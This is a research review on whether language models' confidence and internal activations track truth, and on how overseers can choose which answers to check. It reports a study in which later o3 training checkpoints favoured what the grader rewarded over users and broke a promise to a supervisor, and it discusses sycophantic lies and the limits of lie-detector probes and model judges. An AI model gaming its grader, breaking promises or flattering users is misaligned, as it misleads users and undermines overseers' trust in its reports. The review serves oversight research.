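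A chatbot told to be enthusiastic and validating did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 11.8%. The harm therefore seems to come from the choice of examples rather than from praise, and a chatbot could choose unhelpful examples without any tendency to please. Even so, a user who comes away more certain may state the opinion more firmly next time, and most of the models that Botas and colleagues tested would then shift further towards it.

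### Answers that follow the grader

In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a grader, which may be a program or another model. A model could learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, even when the user or developer wants something else. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the user or developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which graders preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on the reverse. If the first copy then uses the style that graders preferred in its documents more than the second copy does, the model is following the grader. Teaching the model only about graders would have left the result ambiguous, since it might have assumed that users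 wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, though the trend was weak or mixed on some tests. Their answers changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that the later versions were simply better at learning from the documents.

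In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it then needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader who rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader who rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In log odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

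The tests used unfinished versions of o3, not the released model, and concerned coding style and honesty rather than factual answers. But the result raises a problem for training when the grader can be wrong. A model that has learned to follow the grader could give a wrong answer because the grader believes it, and would receive the same reward as a model that gave that answer by mistake.

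## Can truth be measured separately from likelihood?

Researchers can partly separate truth from likelihood. Comparing a claim's probability after two opposite prompts cancels much of the effect of its wording, and simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations can pick out true answers even when false ones are more probable. Both methods become unreliable in some settings, such as role-play or Hindi text. Researchers have also tested them mostly on claims that people and models already get right, so it is unclear whether they measure truth or common belief.

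### One claim after two prompts

The true claim about Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau, is probably less likely as text than the false one about Sydney. Srey and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring each claim twice, once after the words "The following statement is factually true:" and once after the same words with "false" in place of "true".

The score comes from Bayes' rule:

odds that a claim is true = P(claim | true) / P(claim | false) × share of true claims / share of false claims

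P(claim | true) is the probability that someone stating a true fact would state this one. Nobody knows that number, so Srey and colleagues substitute the model's probability for the claim after the "true" prompt, and do the same with the "false" prompt. If half of all claims are true, the last factor is 1, which leaves

score = log p(claim | "true" prompt) − log p(claim | "false" prompt)

and the probability that the claim is true is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

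Suppose the claim about Ngerulmud has a log probability of −30 after the "true" prompt and −32 after the "false" one, while the claim about Sydney has −12 and −11. The Sydney claim is false, but it is far more probable after either prompt. Subtracting the second log probability from the first gives a score of 2 for Ngerulmud and −1 for Sydney. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27, so the true claim ranks higher.

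The subtraction works because the model's errors matter only where they differ between the prompts. If a rare name lowers both log probabilities by 5, the score stays the same. Srey and colleagues turn this into a bound. When the errors after the two prompts have the same average and the same standard deviation s, and a correlation of r,

calibration error ≤ s × √(1 − r) / (2√2)

With s = 1, the bound is 0.35 for unrelated errors and 0.11 for errors correlated at 0.9. Calibration error here is a root-mean-square average, not the ECE used elsewhere. The formula assumes that the share of true claims is known. It doesn't show whether real errors are correlated, which Srey and colleagues treat as an open empirical question.

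They tested the method on 48,680 short statements on six topics in eight languages, using 12 base models with up to 14 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. In practice they divided each score by the number of tokens and averaged over five differently worded pairs of prompts. The table shows the AUROC of four measures:

| Measure | English | Hindi | Thai | Average of eight languages |
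|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two prompts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| P(True), rescaled against "False" | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Much of the gain comes from comparing the two prompts. The log probability after the "true" prompt alone had an average AUROC of 0.63, and the log probability after the "false" prompt alone had an average of 0.60. Asking the model for a verdict worked about as well on average, provided one compared the probability of "True" with that of "False".

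### Well calibrated but uninformative

The new score had its lowest calibration errors in the languages where it ranked claims worst. Its expected calibration error was 0.060 in Hindi and 0.064 in Thai, compared with 0.158 in English. The errors were low because the score was close to a constant 0.5, which would get a Brier score of 0.25. Its own Brier scores were 0.248 in Hindi and 0.246 in Thai. Half the claims were true, so a score near 0.5 for every claim is well calibrated but gives almost no information about whether a particular claim is true.

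Dividing the score by length probably contributes to this. If the claim about Ngerulmud has ten tokens, its score falls from 2 to 0.2 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.55. Claims of equal length keep the same ranking, but the probabilities understate the strength of the evidence.

Srey and colleagues also varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90%. When they kept assuming an even split, ECE rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes. One would expect this from probabilities close to 0.5 when only 10% or 90% of the claims are true. Supplying the correct share lowered ECE to as little as 0.04 without changing the ranking. Anyone using the method on real text has to estimate that share, and the model's output doesn't provide it.

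Post-training had a similar mixed effect. ECE improved from 0.140 in base models to 0.088 in instruction-tuned models in chat format, but AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.652. Judged by calibration alone, the instruction-tuned models would look better, even though their set-up was less informative.

The models may know facts that their poor results in Hindi don't reflect. Srey and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to give each Hindi claim the same score as its English translation, without using labels for which claims were true. On new claims, AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English, so at least some of the missing information was available in the model but did not show up in its Hindi probabilities. Training the model to match the two underlying log probabilities, rather than only their difference, left AUROC at 0.571.

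### Reading the model's activations

Instead of using a model's output, one can look at the numbers it computes on the way there. At each layer, the network represents each token by a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b using statements already labelled true or false. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a statement's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction. In the simplest probe in *The Geometry of Truth*, the weights are the average activations of the true statements minus those of the false ones.

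Marks and Tegmark used the negated statements described earlier to check that their probes were not just detecting probable text. They also trained a probe to recognise likely endings, using 10,000 texts that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. This probe distinguished true from false statements well on Spanish translations, where probable statements are usually true, but did worse than chance on some sets where probable statements are usually false.

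Probes trained on true and false statements did much better. In the larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Training on statements together with their opposites generally helped, because otherwise a probe can learn to detect whether "Paris" and "France" belong together rather than whether the statement is true.

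In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of this success the wording of the statements could explain. A classifier given only short sequences of letters and words, without the model's activations, was right on 97% to 99% of the number comparisons, so high accuracy within those sets reveals little about the model. But when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the text classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 97% for the published probes. Transfer between subjects is therefore much stronger evidence than accuracy on a single subject.

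Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction they found. They added it to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards "true". On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model becomes as confident in these statements as it is in true ones, the effect in LLaMA-2-13B was 0.85 for their simple probe. A logistic regression probe trained on the same statements had an effect of only 0.33, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. So a direction that classifies statements accurately may not be the one that most influences the model.

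The direction learned from likely and unlikely endings also had an effect of 0.70, even though it was a poor guide to truth in general. This may be because probability and truth nearly coincide on Spanish translations. A direction that changes the model's verdict therefore doesn't necessarily represent truth.

### Why probes and outputs disagree

Probes often classify statements more accurately than the model's own answers do. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and found that few were best described as the model encoding the truth but giving a different answer.

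"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) distinguishes three ways a model's output can disagree with a probe. In confabulation, the output is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the output on others. In "deception", which the paper puts in quotation marks because it doesn't mean to imply intent, the output is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 when the correct answer is "no". A probe that gives "no" 0.55 is only just right, which is poor evidence of hidden knowledge, and a probability of 0.95 would be better evidence.

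Confident contradictions between outputs and probes were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probes also made many errors. GPT-J's outputs were right 50.4% of the time there, and the probe was right 71.0% of the time. On a set of science questions, the outputs were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, while combining their predictions in a weighted average raised accuracy to 90.5%. Because the average improved on the probe, the outputs must have contained information the probe had missed.

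The comparison also favours the probe because it learns from many labelled examples, whereas the model had to answer without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the question sets, its own answers became more accurate than the original model's probe on the science questions and on CREAK, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points. They used only one prompt per question set and suspect that a better one would have changed the results, especially on CREAK. Part of the gap between probes and outputs may therefore be due to poor prompts.

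### When false answers are more probable

An assistant's honest replies are usually also its more probable ones, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect probability instead of truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two and tested eight earlier probes, one in two versions, on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models.

The likelihood test gives the model a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the previous answers are wrong. After 16 rounds, the model always assigned a higher probability to a wrong answer to the next question than to the right one. A probe that detects truth should still score the right answer higher.

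Two further tests separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one, the model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but is free to say otherwise. In the other, only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replies either "(13)" or "[11]".

The main data set has 8,916 replies to factual questions, half from an ordinary assistant and half from the same models playing one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could separate these replies just by recognising the role-play instruction. The researchers therefore also placed both replies after the same instruction, so that only the replies differed. These are the AUROC figures for Llama, with each probe described by its training data:

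| Training data | Replies after their own prompts | Replies after the same role-play prompt | Likelihood test | Private belief test | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| True statements, with instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
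| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' new mixture | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Scores on the likelihood test varied widely. Of the nine earlier versions, five scored between 0.40 and 0.72, one scored 0.79, and three scored close to 1. So a truth probe need not depend on probability, but many do to some extent. Even a score near 1 is weaker evidence than it appears, because each quiz question came with its correct answer, marked as a "factual assessment". A probe could pass if the activations recorded only whether the reply matched that answer.

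Nearly all the earlier probes failed the formatting test, scoring well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They tended to rate a wrong answer that followed the formatting instructions as more truthful than a right answer that didn't. The one exception had its direction reversed and gave the wrong order every time on the private belief test.

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression, and its advantage comes from its training data. Like one of the earlier probes, it learns from plain and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions about chemical symbols with an instruction to answer incorrectly. In one example, the system prompt requires the answer "No" and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "Yes" as the honest one, even though the model assigns "No" a probability above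 99%. The probe therefore can't succeed in training by detecting likelihood or obedience.

The training was thus meant to produce perfect scores on the likelihood and formatting tests, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The role-play result is better evidence, because the probe's training data included no such characters. Leaving out the chemistry and applying the same method to cities and Spanish words gave almost identical results, so the improvement came from the conflict between truth and instruction rather than the extra subject.

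A probe meant to detect truth can probably respond to other properties instead. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three tests, but only 0.17 on replies after the same role-play prompt. The new probe averaged at least 0.90 on every model but did worse with some fictional characters. Its AUROC on Gemma 3 was 0.69 for a wizard from the world of *Harry Potter*. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about fictional worlds that people have described at length may be hard to separate from facts about the real world.

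### One direction or several

If a model represented truth in a single way, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on every other kind. Marks and Tegmark found that the representation depended on the model's size. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, so a probe trained on one form would have labeled true statements of the other form false, and false ones true. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both forms separated along a common direction.

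Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialised directions for truth. They trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes were little better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user.

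A probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up features peculiar to it, so its failure to transfer doesn't rule out a common direction. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their data sets, it did well on all of them. They then removed the shared directions from the activations and trained a new probe on each kind of statement. Each new probe still worked on its own kind but performed close to chance on the others, so the activations also contained information specific to each kind.

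It is less clear that the shared direction represents truth. In one of the data sets, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as a lie because it breaks the user's expectation. A probe that does well on both this set and ordinary facts must respond to something closer to honesty in context than to factual truth alone.

The sycophancy data have a related problem. The user claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and the researchers treat the answer the model gives without the user's opinion as what it really believes. But a model that deferred to an expert might have changed its belief as well as its answer. In that case the reply would not be a lie, and a truth probe should not flag it as one.

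Post-training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect with probes trained on other kinds of truth. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on the base version and 0.62 on the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in the activations may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the comparison does not establish a cause.

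They also tried to improve a smaller Llama's answers to factual questions by shifting its activations. Specialised directions raised the odds of the right answer against a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small. A general direction may therefore be useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't help correct it.

A single direction also has no obvious place for claims the model has no information about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested probes on true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only to separate true from false often confidently classified the invented statements as one or the other, even when an added step let them abstain. Probes trained on all three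 groups did much better across 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the direction that picks out true statements was only partly opposed to the one that picks out false statements. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, the two directions would be exact opposites. The third group is harder to interpret because its invented names are also unfamiliar strings of letters. A probe could detect that "Staakess" is an odd word without detecting that the model lacks knowledge, so real but obscure places would make a better test.

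Activations also depend on the surrounding text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put related sentences before a claim and measured how far the probe's output moved. A supporting sentence should raise the output, and an unrelated one should not change it. But when probes were trained on claims alone, unrelated sentences or random characters often moved the output about as much as relevant sentences did. Training with relevant sentences reduced this effect but did not remove it. The models had 7 or 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may be less easily affected.

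### Truth, common belief and what a persona would say

The main objection to all these methods is that truth is correlated with other properties in the data used to build and test them. It is true that Paris is in France, but most people also believe it, reliable authors write it, and an honest assistant says it. A probe trained on such statements could learn any of these properties and get the same score. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements are too uncontroversial to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

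The method of Srey and colleagues has this weakness because a base model that predicts text well learns what people write after "The following statement is factually true:", and people write what they believe. Suppose writers label a myth true 80% of the time and false 20%, and use the two labels equally often overall. By Bayes' rule, the myth is four times as probable after the "true" label as after the "false" one. A perfect predictor of this text would give the myth a 0.8 probability of being true, and removing the effects of wording wouldn't change that.

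The experiments do more to answer the worry about personas. When Llama played a flat-earther, the new probe of von Klinski and colleagues still rated the statement that the Earth is round as true, although the character would deny it. In the private belief test, too, the probe's ratings matched correct arithmetic rather than the character's view. A probe can therefore track truth regardless of the role a model is playing, at least for short replies to a single question. von Klinski and colleagues did not test long conversations, in which a model may drift into a role without being instructed to.

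But even if the probe is unaffected by an assigned persona, it could still be tracking the default one, the helpful assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately measure agreement with what this assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. They also discarded every question the assistant answered incorrectly. In the remaining data, the assistant's usual answer is always true, so the results can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or the assistant's usual answer.

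They left out the questions that would settle this, where the assistant sincerely gives a false answer and the researchers know the true one. If a probe trained on other subjects still rated the true answer higher on those questions, it would be detecting something beyond what the assistant would say. Liu and colleagues found cases where a probe was right and the output was wrong, but they trained each probe on labelled examples from the same question set, and on most sets the probe and the output rarely contradicted each other with confidence.

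Better labels would be difficult to get for the hardest questions. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, the labels record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. If the people who supply the labels share a misconception, a probe that reproduces it will look more accurate when tested against those labels than one that detects the truth.

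## Can confidence decide which answers of a stronger model need checking?

Confidence can be used to choose which answers to check if wrong answers tend to get low confidence on the task at hand. To find out whether they do, someone has to verify a random sample of the confident answers. In some tests, checking the least confident answers would catch many errors, but the benefit varies widely with the model and the task. Verifying a sample is harder when the model is stronger than its overseer, the person or model judging its output. Another model used as a checker may make the same mistakes, and a reference answer may be wrong.

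### Accepting the confident answers

An overseer who can't check everything can rank the answers by confidence, accept those above a threshold and check the rest. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the two numbers they use to describe its results. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the average loss on those answers, which here means their error rate. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if answers with higher confidence are more often correct, also lowers the risk.

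Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the overseer checks the 200 least confident and corrects every error among them. The result depends on where the errors are:

| Relation between confidence and errors | Errors among the 200 checked | Errors among the 800 accepted | Error rate of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most errors have low confidence | 80 | 20 | 2.5% |
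| Confidence is unrelated to truth | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| Most errors are familiar falsehoods | 5 | 95 | 11.9% |

In the last row, the model assigns high confidence to common myths and low confidence to some unusual truths. As a result, the accepted answers have a higher error rate than the original 1,000, of which 10% were wrong.

The checks would also be most reassuring in that case. Only 2.5% of the least confident answers are wrong, so an overseer who trusts the ranking would expect even fewer errors among the accepted answers. Checking only the least confident answers therefore can't reveal that the ranking has failed.

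With a fixed budget of 200 checks, only the ranking of answers by confidence matters. Calibration matters too if the overseer sets the threshold by weighing costs, an approach that *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970. If a check costs $5 and an undetected error costs $100, an answer is worth checking when its chance of being wrong is above 5%. If post-training has inflated a model's confidence, the model might assign 97% to answers that are right 85% of the time. The overseer would then skip the $5 check on these answers, and undetected errors would cost an average of $15 per answer.

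### Auditing what was accepted

The scheme works if the score ranks errors low, if it still does so on the new task, and if someone can verify a sample of the answers. The sample has to include accepted answers, chosen at random. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 1%:

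0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the overseer needs about 300 checks that find no errors. If one error turns up, the overseer needs about 475 checks to support the same conclusion.

Discovering that the scheme has failed badly takes far fewer checks. If 11.9% of the accepted answers are wrong, 24 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

The need for about 300 checks hardly depends on how many answers the model gives, so an audit adds little work for a system that answers a million questions but a lot for a small batch. With only 800 accepted answers, about 250 checks would be enough, which is still more than the 200 the overseer made in the first place.

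This assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who overlooks half of them at random would need about 600 clean checks instead of 300. An auditor who believes the same myth as the model will not recognise that error, however many answers they check.

One can also use labelled answers to set the threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that uses questions with known answers to calculate, for each possible threshold, an upper confidence bound on the error rate of the accepted answers. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound below a chosen target. This gives a finite-sample guarantee with any confidence score. But the guarantee extends to new questions only if they resemble the labelled ones, and an overseer may want a stronger model for questions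 that nobody has answered yet.

### How much selective answering helps

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measured the gains for five small open models (1.1 to 8 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log probability per token. Phalod then compared two confidence scores for that choice, one based on the same token probabilities and the other on the model's P(True) for its own answer.

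On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, P(True) worked much better than token probabilities for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accepting the 80% of answers with the highest token probabilities gave an error rate of 36.9% among the accepted answers, while accepting the 80% with the highest P(True) gave 27.1%. Some errors were bound to remain, because the overseer checks only 20% of the answers. If 40% of a model's answers are wrong, even a perfect ranking leaves 25% of the accepted ones wrong.

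On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, the same change lowered Qwen's error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%. For some other models P(True) was harmful. The table shows the AUROC of both scores:

| Model and questions | Token probabilities | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
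| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

An overseer who had tested P(True) with Qwen on science questions would therefore have overestimated how well it works on misconceptions. A model that has learned a myth may well rate its own answer as true, which would explain the difference, although Phalod warns that the two question sets don't isolate the cause. The prompt's wording also mattered. On TruthfulQA, a smaller Qwen model's AUROC was 0.548 with one prompt and 0.620 with another that presented the task as an audit.

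The gain on science questions also depends on the baseline. For Qwen, the average per-token probability was a weak baseline, barely better than guessing. The total probability of the whole answer, which requires no extra computation, was often a stronger baseline and often beat P(True) on TruthfulQA.

### Errors made with high certainty

A model can be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They kept only the trivia and search questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers.

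An error counted as certain if the model's confidence was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above it. The result was similar for three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, and semantic entropy. Instruction tuning made high-certainty errors more common. About 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in one Mistral base model, and of at least 0.9 in the tuned version.

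*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, found that ordinary prompts also cause such errors, including prompts that ask for accuracy. A Llama model that had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". With ordinary prompts, 9% to 43% of these errors were above the certainty threshold. Errors above the threshold were also more likely than other errors to recur under different prompts, so they were not just noise around the threshold.

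These percentages cover only errors on questions the model could answer. With ordinary prompts, the Llama model gave wrong answers to about 5% of the trivia questions it knew, or roughly 3% of all the questions. It consistently failed on another 31% of all the questions. Errors on known questions were therefore only about a tenth of all its errors, and the studies don't show how often the model was certain when it made the others.

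Other results suggest that some confident answers are wrong. Tan and colleagues found many errors that a model repeated in every sample. In the *HACK* experiments, methods that relied on certainty missed many of the errors the model made with certainty, while probes of its activations missed fewer. Probes may therefore be a useful second signal, though there are doubts about what they measure.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

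If people can't check the doubtful answers, another model might. This helps most when the two models make different mistakes.

Suppose a strong model is right on 90% of 1,000 four-option questions, and a weaker judge, right on 80%, accepts an answer only if it would have chosen the same one. If their errors are independent, both are right on 720 questions and both are wrong on 20. Suppose they choose the same wrong option on 12 of those 20. The judge then accepts 732 answers, of which 12, or 1.6%, are wrong. But it rejects 180 correct answers because it got those questions wrong.

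Now suppose the judge is also wrong on all 100 questions that the strong model gets wrong. If they again agree on 60% of these, the judge accepts 60 wrong answers. It accepts 860 answers in total, so 7.0% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 10% without a judge.

The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen a wrong option at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different companies and designs.

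Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong options would attract any reader who didn't know the answer. Some of the shared "errors" may also be right answers to questions with a faulty answer key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined about 1,000 cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. An automated checker, whose work people then validated, found that the key was wrong in 23.8% of these cases and right in 65.4%, so most of the agreement was real shared error.

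Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models are often right on the same questions by chance, so an older measure called error consistency subtracts the overlap one would expect:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. In the example above, independent errors give an overlap of 0.74 and an error consistency of 0, and these rise to 0.90 and 0.62 when the judge shares all the strong model's errors. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by using the models' probabilities and counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

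They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen to be correct, and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen had scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

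Among 130 models from a public leaderboard, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results are correlations. If the trend has continued, a stronger judge would reject fewer right answers than a weak one, but switching to it might help less with catching the strong model's errors.

Kim and colleagues found that judges typically overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that relies on its own answers can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. In the example with independent errors, it would put the strong model's accuracy at 73% instead of 90%.

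Models share some errors much less often. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues took questions that two models both knew and compared the sets of questions each got wrong after a change of prompt. The sets overlapped by only 9% to 16% of their combined size. Independent errors at the same rates would have overlapped by roughly 2% to 7%, so the models' errors were still somewhat related, but when one model was wrong, the other was usually right. Tan and colleagues likewise found that a large Llama model rarely repeated the consistent errors of a Qwen model. A second model is likely to be more useful for detecting lapses on questions the first model knows than for detecting misconceptions that both learned from similar text.

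Sending doubtful cases to another model can also lower accuracy. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested a small model trained to draw conclusions from research articles, and sent 10% of its cases to Gemma 4, a general 31-billion-parameter model. In one setting, combined accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.9%, because Gemma was right on those cases about 11 percentage points less often than the small model had been. In another setting, accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 80.0%. Because a doubtful answer can still be better than the overseer's, *READY or Not* (2026) proposes measuring the reliability of the whole system, including the people who review the difficult cases.

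### Judges that prefer predictable text

Model judges also tend to favour text they assign a high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern within families of models, such as those from one developer. Judges gave responses from their own family an average log probability of −0.69 per token (a typical token probability of 0.50), compared with −1.38 (0.25) for other responses. Judges also preferred their own family's responses, but the estimated preference fell by 61% after accounting for how predictable the responses were. This doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference, since some other quality could make a response both easier to predict and better.

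Predictability also explains only part of judges' preferences. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the quarter of responses that each judge found most predictable. On a scale where 1 means no preference, judges' preference for their own responses was still 1.48 for coding tasks, though only 1.03 for health questions. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was between −0.3 and −0.4. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones at the same difference in perplexity.

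This bias is a particular problem for an overseer who filters by string probability. The filter accepts answers to which the model gave a high probability, and a judge trained on similar text will probably give them a high probability too. A fluent, familiar falsehood could then pass both the filter and the audit. The size of this effect is unknown because these studies measured which responses judges preferred, not how many false claims they missed.

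### When the reference answer is wrong

A strong model and its overseer can also disagree because the overseer is mistaken. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an expert's solution and a numerical answer that a model could not easily guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several of them wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and every corrected solution agreed with the model. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

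Other physics tests have had the same problem on a larger scale. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six benchmarks and sort 308 apparent model errors by cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 |
| Right answer that the grader marked wrong | 95 |
| Mistake by the model | 19 |

In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity. In another, a question about the energy of a magnetic system left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. After corrections and the removal of flawed questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, up from 47.3%.

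The table doesn't show that 94% of all apparent errors are false alarms, because on four of the six benchmarks the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. When a strong model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer, that is a good sign that the answer key is faulty. The review also couldn't find wrong answers that had been marked correct because they matched a wrong key, so corrections on these four benchmarks could almost only raise the scores.

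Faulty reference answers also occur outside physics. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a test of tax calculations whose reference answers came from a program. The program had left out a rule that one amount can't fall below zero, and adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 answers. Such errors spread when researchers build new tests from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from the maths set GSM8K and the general-knowledge set MMLU-Pro in several later benchmarks.

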